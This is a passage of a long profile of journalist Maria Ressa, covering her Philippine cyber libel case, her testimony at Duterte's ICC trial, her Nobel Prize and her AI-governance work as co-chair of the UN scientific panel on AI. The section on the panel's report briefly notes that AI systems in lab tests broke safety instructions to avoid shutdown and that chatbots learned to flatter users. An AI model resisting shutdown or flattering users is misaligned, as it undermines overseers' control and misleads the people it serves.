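Duterte's spokesmen said that the president had nothing to do with a quarrel between a private businessman and a news company. Press-freedom groups called it political persecution, and Hold the Line, which represents more than 80 organisations, described the cases as a campaign of harassment. Both descriptions contain some truth. Keng had a real grievance, because a news site had repeated a serious accusation from a secret document that neither he nor its readers could examine. In many democracies, a newspaper might have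 lost a civil suit over it. But criminal charges in the Philippines are filed by state prosecutors, who pursued a seven-year-old article on the basis of one corrected letter while other agencies were trying to close the company and jail its chief executive for tax evasion. No known document shows that Duterte ordered the prosecution, but officials had heard him denounce Rappler on television and had little need of an order.

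In March 2026 Solicitor General Darlene Berberabe reversed the government's position and asked the Supreme Court to acquit Ressa and Santos, arguing that the prosecution had started too late. *SolGen asks SC to acquit Maria Ressa, Reynaldo Santos Jr* (2026), a Rappler report reposted by the trading site MEXC, gives her reasoning. Estacio-Montesa had relied on *Tolentino v. People*, an earlier case that allowed 15 years to prosecute cyber libel. In 2023 a division of the Supreme Court ruled in *Causing v. People* that the limit is one year from the day the offended person discovers the statement. Keng discovered the article in 2016, so under this rule the time ran out in 2017, but prosecutors didn't go to court until February 2019.

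Sources differ on when Keng first complained. Rappler's report gives 2018, but Manila Bulletin's *OSG asks SC to acquit Rappler's Ressa, Santos of cyber libel* (2026) gives 2017, which might have been within a year of his discovery. Berberabe argued that the complaint, the investigation and the charge all came after the deadline.

Her argument soon grew stronger because of a defeat for her own office. The Solicitor General had asked the full Supreme Court to overturn *Causing*, and the justices refused in April 2026. *SC upholds one-year prescription period for cyber libel* (Tinsay, 2026) reports that they regarded cyber libel as ordinary libel committed through a computer, to which the ordinary one-year limit applies. They added that *Tolentino* was not binding because the court had issued it as an unsigned resolution (Newsbytes.PH, 2026). The ruling removed the trial judge's basis for treating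 the prosecution as timely.

The Solicitor General can only recommend an acquittal, and Bulatlat's *SC decision on Rappler case another victory for press freedom* (2026) noted that Ressa's appeal was still before the Supreme Court in April 2026. An acquittal on Berberabe's grounds would also leave in place the view that the article was republished. Her office's statement, which GMA News quoted, still described it as "re-published in 2014". If that view stands, a Philippine editor who corrects a spelling mistake in an old story may open it to prosecution as a new publication.

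In another ruling, which newspapers reported in November 2026, the Supreme Court acquitted Jade Karla Tan, who had accused a mayor of corruption on Facebook (Murcia, 2026, *SC: Cyber libel requires 'actual malice'*). Prosecutors had to prove that she knew her statements were false or seriously doubted them, and her failure to check them was not enough. Estacio-Montesa had relied heavily on such a failure, but the ruling is of limited help to Ressa because the court set this standard for statements about public officers, and Keng was a businessman.

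### Testimony at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for the most serious crimes when their own countries do not. Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025, and the government of his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, flew him to the Netherlands. His trial opened on 30 November 2026. He pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity, which cover murders and attempted murders between 2011 and 2019, when he was mayor of Davao and then president.

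Ressa, by then a Nobel laureate, testified on 1 December as the first prosecution witness. Cole (2026) reported in *Nobel Peace Prize winner waves at Duterte as she testifies* that she did not notice Duterte at first, then waved and said hello. She told the judges that Rappler's work had changed after Duterte became president because its reporters were covering killings every day, and that "all of us were horrified". She wept several times. Gulf News reported in *Duterte ICC trial* (2026) that people in the public gallery jeered when she said that this was not the country she called home.

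Much of her evidence was about disinformation. Her account of how social media worked in the Philippines was so detailed that the presiding judge, Joanna Korner, called herself a technophobe and asked for a simpler explanation. On 2 December Ressa argued that online attacks had led to physical harm. Her main example, according to *Ressa's testimony proves a culture of impunity during Duterte presidency* (Umil, 2026), was the human rights group Karapatan. A government task force against communist insurgents had attacked the group, and 15 of its members were killed during Duterte's presidency. She also cited the killings of 23 journalists and 66 lawyers in those years.

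These figures show how dangerous such work was under Duterte, but not that a post caused a particular death. The people who attacked Karapatan online may have shared a target with the killers without directing or inspiring them. To prove a connection, prosecutors would need evidence about individual killers and their motives.

Duterte's lead counsel, Peter Haynes, focused on what Ressa had seen herself. *Ressa: no firsthand account of killings* (Apacible, 2026) reports that she acknowledged she had not witnessed any of the killings or visited the scenes, and that she relied on other journalists and on sources. Haynes asked what showed that these deaths were part of the war on drugs and not the work of rival gangs or vigilantes. Ressa answered that there was a policy "aimed at creating this system of impunity", and that Duterte had announced it repeatedly and given orders.

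Her use of the word "policy" matters legally because, under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, killings are crimes against humanity only if they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or an organisation. Ressa can speak with authority about what Duterte said in public, what he told her in 2015 and what happened to her newsroom, but not about who ordered a given shooting. Her admission of this does the prosecution little harm as long as other witnesses can say who gave the orders.

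Haynes's question about gangs and vigilantes is better answered by looking at figures that the Philippine Truth Commission, which is compiling a register of the dead, released the same week. Apacible reports that the commission documented 151 killings in the 30 days before 1 July 2016, when Duterte promised to protect police who killed drug suspects, and 671 in the 30 days after. Closer counting might explain part of that rise, but it cannot easily explain why documented killings fell by 58%, and those attributed to police by 91%, when police withdrew from the campaign early in 2017. Killings by police rose more than fivefold after they returned in March. Gangs with their own quarrels would have had little reason to time their killings to police operations. The commission has 8,320 names for 2016 to 2022 and calls this a minimum. Police have acknowledged about 6,000 deaths, while rights groups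 put the number as high as 30,000.

The defence wants the judges to dismiss the case (*Duterte's lawyer urges ICC to throw out case*, 2026). Haynes told them that life in the Philippines "went on as normal" during the campaign and that Duterte was not attacking the civilian population. He added that the court had never secured a conviction for crimes against humanity committed outside an armed conflict. This argument relies on the court's short record, since the Rome Statute does not require an armed conflict for such crimes. Haynes also accused Marcos of surrendering Duterte only because Marcos had fallen out with Duterte's daughter Sara, the vice president. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on who ordered the killings.

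The prosecution is relying heavily on Duterte's own speeches, including a video in which he says he warned people to leave his city and then killed them. His lawyers do not dispute the recordings, but say the prosecution has cherry-picked the most profane passages and left out those in which he told police to obey the law. The judges will have to decide which instructions his officers took seriously, and will need to hear from people inside the police to do so. Prosecutors may call up to 100 witnesses, and a verdict could take years.

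## The Nobel Peace Prize, Columbia University and AI governance, 2021 to 2026

Ressa was on bail and appealing her cyber libel conviction when the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced on 8 October 2021 that she would share the Peace Prize with Dmitry Muratov, editor of the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta. She used the worldwide audience the prize gave her mainly to argue for limits on technology companies, first over social media and later over AI.

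### The prize and the ten-point plan

The committee honoured both editors for defending freedom of expression, which it called "a precondition for democracy and lasting peace". According to the Nobel Prize's page on Ressa, she exposed the violence of Duterte's government and documented how people used social media to spread fake news and harass opponents. Muratov helped found Novaya Gazeta in 1993 and kept it critical of the Kremlin after six of its journalists were murdered. The committee treated the pair as representatives of all journalists who work under such pressure.

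No journalist had won the prize since Carl von Ossietzky, the German editor who exposed his country's secret rearmament and received the 1935 award. The committee argued that independent reporting protects people against war propaganda. That argument soon gained support when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made it a crime to contradict the army's account of the war. Despite the prize, Novaya Gazeta suspended publication the next month.

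Ressa's Nobel lecture, in Oslo on 10 December 2021, was largely about American technology companies. Platforms such as Facebook sell advertising and earn more the longer people stay, so their software promotes posts that people are likely to react to. She argued that lies laced with anger and hate spread faster and further than facts because they get strong reactions. People who see different facts cannot agree on what is happening, so as voters they cannot hold a government to account. She compared the damage to that of an atom bomb and called for new institutions like the ones that states created after 1945.

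The best-known evidence for Ressa's argument is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), in which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter. Users were 70% more likely to share the false ones. But automated accounts spread true and false stories at about the same rate, which suggests that the difference came from people's own choices. A later experiment fits her argument less well. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Facebook's owner Meta, gave some American users a feed that showed the newest posts first. After three months these users were no less polarised, and they had seen more material from untrustworthy sources. The experiment changed individual feeds in one country, so it cannot show what would happen if everyone's feed changed,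 or what happened in the Philippines. Ressa had good evidence that lies spread faster, but weaker evidence that ranking by engagement is the main reason.

Ressa and Muratov presented a ten-point plan based on this argument at a conference in Oslo in September 2022. They asked democratic governments to pass strong privacy laws, fund journalists under attack, and make technology companies publish independent assessments of their effect on human rights. Six of the points were for the European Union, which had just agreed its main laws on digital platforms. Ressa and Muratov wanted the EU to enforce those laws strictly and ban "surveillance advertising", which uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement. In the last point, they asked the UN to appoint a special envoy for the safety of journalists.

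Surprisingly for two editors, they demanded that new technology laws contain no special exemptions for the media, because governments that produce propaganda could claim them too. The EU's Media Freedom Act of 2024 went some way in the opposite direction by generally requiring large platforms to give recognised media companies 24 hours to respond before removing their content.

### University posts and two books

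Ressa held two fellowships at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2021, one at its Shorenstein Center, which studies the press and politics, and one at its Center for Public Leadership. In autumn 2023 she became a distinguished fellow at Columbia University's new Institute of Global Politics, where she leads projects on AI and democracy. She has been a professor of professional practice at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs since July 2024, while remaining chief executive of Rappler.

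In May 2024 Ressa gave the commencement speech at Harvard, where students had been protesting over the war in Gaza. Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman, had accused her of antisemitism because a Rappler editorial likened Israel to Hitler. Ressa told the graduates that she had been "called antisemitic, by power and money", and a Harvard rabbi, Hirschy Zarchi, walked off the stage. Ressa has denied the accusation.

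*How to Stand Up to a Dictator* (2022) is partly a memoir. It follows Ressa from her childhood to the court cases and draws a lesson from each stage, such as deciding in advance which lines you will not cross. Like her Nobel lecture, it argues that Facebook's design helped Duterte to power and then helped his supporters intimidate critics. Ressa recommends education for the long term and legislation for the medium term. Until those take effect, she wants journalists, civic groups, academics and lawyers to work together.

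Ressa had already tried collective fact-checking before the May 2022 election, when Rappler helped organise #FactsFirstPH, in which more than 100 groups checked claims, spread the corrections and prepared legal action. Ferdinand Marcos Jr, whose family had benefited from years of online videos glorifying his father's rule, won with almost 59% of the vote. He might have won by more without the project, so the result doesn't prove that the method failed. But it fits Ressa's diagnosis, that the platforms' design is the problem, better than it fits her remedy. If she is right about the design, volunteers correcting individual lies will always be behind.

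Her next book was *The Fight Back: A Citizen's Guide to Standing Up to Dictators* (2026). PBS News' *Maria Ressa offers a guide to defending democracy in 'The Fight Back'* (2026) presents it as a sequel about newer threats to the freedoms she had defended under Duterte. In interviews that autumn, she also asked ordinary people to press politicians for laws.

### From social media to AI

Ressa could apply her argument to AI with little change, because the software that ranks posts on Facebook is a form of AI. The Star's *Releasing AI into the wild ‘like open-sourcing the Manhattan Project’* (2023) reports that she told a media conference in Singapore, six months after the release of ChatGPT, that the first generation of AI had weaponised fear, anger and hate, and that the new one would lead to "weaponising intimacy". A chatbot writes to one person and can learn what keeps that person talking,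 whereas a feed can only choose among what people have posted.

By September 2026 she had added a third wave to her account of AI. She described all three in a Reuters interview in Oslo, which appeared in Chinese in 凤凰网's *诺贝尔和平奖得主雷萨：如果不现在就限制AI，人类将失去自主权* (2026). She said social media captured people's attention and isolated them, and chatbots then exploited their need for closeness. The third wave is AI agents, which she said threaten people's ability to decide for themselves by acting on their behalf. She called regulation a matter of public safety and rejected the objection that it would limit free speech.

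Ressa dismissed the argument, made by President Trump and others, that regulation would make the United States fall behind China. She called it a clever talking point because China protects its own citizens more than Silicon Valley protects its users, and she cited the age restrictions on the Chinese version of TikTok. This example shows that a government can restrict consumer products and still have a strong technology industry. But age limits on a video app do not slow the development of the most advanced AI models, so the example does not address the fear of losing that race.

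She also wants public-interest groups to build communication platforms outside the control of large technology companies, much as cities build parks. Rappler launched one in 2023, an app called Rappler Communities, where readers talk to the newsroom and to one another. It runs on Matrix, an open-source protocol that no single company controls. Rappler has invited other Philippine news organisations to join and plans to offer the model elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Rappler does not need to provoke the app's users in order to sell advertising, but their friends are already on other platforms, the same problem that led Rappler to use Facebook in the first place.

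In 2026 Ressa took the same message to very different audiences. At a summit in Manila, she discussed the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Kiripost's *Manila Summit Warns Against Race to Superintelligence* describes opposition to that race as a central theme of their conversation. IPS News lists her among the participants in a July Vatican assembly on AI and nuclear war. In September she said in Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Laureate Maria Ressa on Trump’s Media Ban, Regulating AI* (2026) that "a small group of countries and companies" should not determine the world's fate. By November her language was more drastic, and she spoke of an "information Armageddon" and "the authoritarian stack", her name for the merging of technology and state power (Myska, *We Face a ‘Tech Coup’ and an ‘Information Armageddon’*, 2026).

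### The call for AI red lines

On 22 September 2025, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. A red line here is an international ban on a use of AI, or a behaviour by an AI system, that is too dangerous to allow. More than 200 prominent people had signed the call. The Jakarta Post's *Scientists urge global AI red lines* (2025) counted 10 Nobel laureates among them, as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), mentions engineered pandemics and large-scale disinformation among the dangers.

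The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to give them "robust enforcement mechanisms". Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* reports that they left the exact lines to negotiation but suggested topics such as lethal autonomous weapons. This vagueness made it easier to collect signatures. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he had signed although he disagreed with the letter's account of what current models do and could not fully endorse its use of the word "soon". The vagueness also postponed the hardest part, since governments that agree AI should have limits may still disagree about what those limits should be.

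In early December 2026, with less than a month until the deadline, governments looked almost certain to miss it. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where member states discuss policy, in July 2026. The *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the second for May 2027. Trump's opposition to regulation is a larger obstacle than the timing of these meetings, because most leading AI companies are American.

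### Co-chair of the UN scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. Governments wanted a body to assess the evidence on AI for all of them, including those with few experts of their own. In February 2026 officials named its 40 members, who serve for three years. They include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. By early March they had chosen Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Ressa, according to MEXC's *Yoshua Bengio, Maria Ressa to co-chair UN’s AI panel* (2026).

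The panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks and released it on 1 July. It found that AI capabilities were improving faster than anyone could measure or control them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites one study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. More than a billion people were using conversational AI every week, but the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and no known method can guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions.

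The panel also described benefits, such as predictions of more than 200 million protein structures, which over three million researchers use. Its main message to governments was that they need evidence to make good rules, but by the time the evidence is conclusive it may be too late to act.

Ressa presented the findings by video from Amsterdam's airport. According to a United Nations transcript, she called them "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists from different countries could only publish what they all accepted. This is plausible for the most alarming claims, but a compromise doesn't always state the minimum that every member believes. She said the most contested findings took the most negotiation, and members who negotiate may accept wording that none of them would have written.

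The part on human rights and democracy covers her own speciality. In her summary, the most urgent change is to stop policing individual posts and regulate the systems that target and amplify them, much the same demand she had made of Facebook. She also repeated a line from her Nobel lecture, that without facts there is no truth, without truth no trust, and without all three no democracy. "That is not speculation," she said, adding that the report contained the evidence. The panel wrote more cautiously in its executive summary that AI contributes to a gradual loss of reliable information, which "can weaken the shared reality" that democratic debate requires.

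Reporters repeatedly asked why the panel made no recommendations. One from AFP pointed out that climate scientists had spent decades describing their problem without getting governments to solve it. Bengio answered that facts become distorted when scientists mix them with political preferences, and that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it avoided prescriptions.

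That separation is harder for her than for most members, because she has campaigned for particular policies. She made the distinction once at the press conference, saying that she was not speaking as a panel chair when she urged journalists to take the findings to the public. But she was speaking as co-chair when she said in the United Nations (2026) press release that the risks "to our species" were too high. A government that dislikes the findings could use such statements to call the panel partisan. Her campaigning is at least public, so readers can take it into account.

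### Criticism of the panel

A week after the release, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the panel had shown that it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They noted that the panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

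They directed it at the panel as a whole and did not mention Ressa's own connection to one of the donors, Omidyar Network, whose investment in Rappler was at the centre of the SEC case. Nothing suggests that this old investment influenced her work for the panel, but a public declaration of interests would cover this kind of link.

Part of the problem comes from the panel's founding resolution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

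In September a British newspaper made a more serious accusation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. The allegation, which concerns the panel as an institution, undermines the UN's assurance in July that members were independent of any company, but it does not show that a donor changed a finding. Investors in AI companies would also seem to gain little from a report's finding that nobody can guarantee control of those companies' products.

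In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) disputes that last point. He argues that warnings about uncontrollable AI are free advertising because they make the product sound powerful. His main objection is to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but the panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio thinks this wording hides who is responsible. For example, the panel wrote that chatbots had developed sycophancy, the habit of flattering users, although companies had trained them in ways that rewarded it and then released them.

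Salvaggio blames the definition mainly on Bengio's interest in extreme risks, but he also criticises Ressa. She and Bengio signed an introductory letter that says power is concentrated in a few companies and governments, and that humans "do not control these systems". He argues that the second statement takes away the ability to act on the first, and that the people responsible for the harms Ressa has documented are effectively absent from the report.

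Salvaggio is right about the wording, but his conclusion goes too far. A law can define AI without mentioning people and still hold them responsible, as the EU's AI Act does by placing duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems. Salvaggio himself quotes the panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. At the launch, two weeks before his article, Bengio had said humans develop the technology under rules and incentives that societies can change. Ressa had complained that companies set their own safety thresholds and nobody outside checks them.
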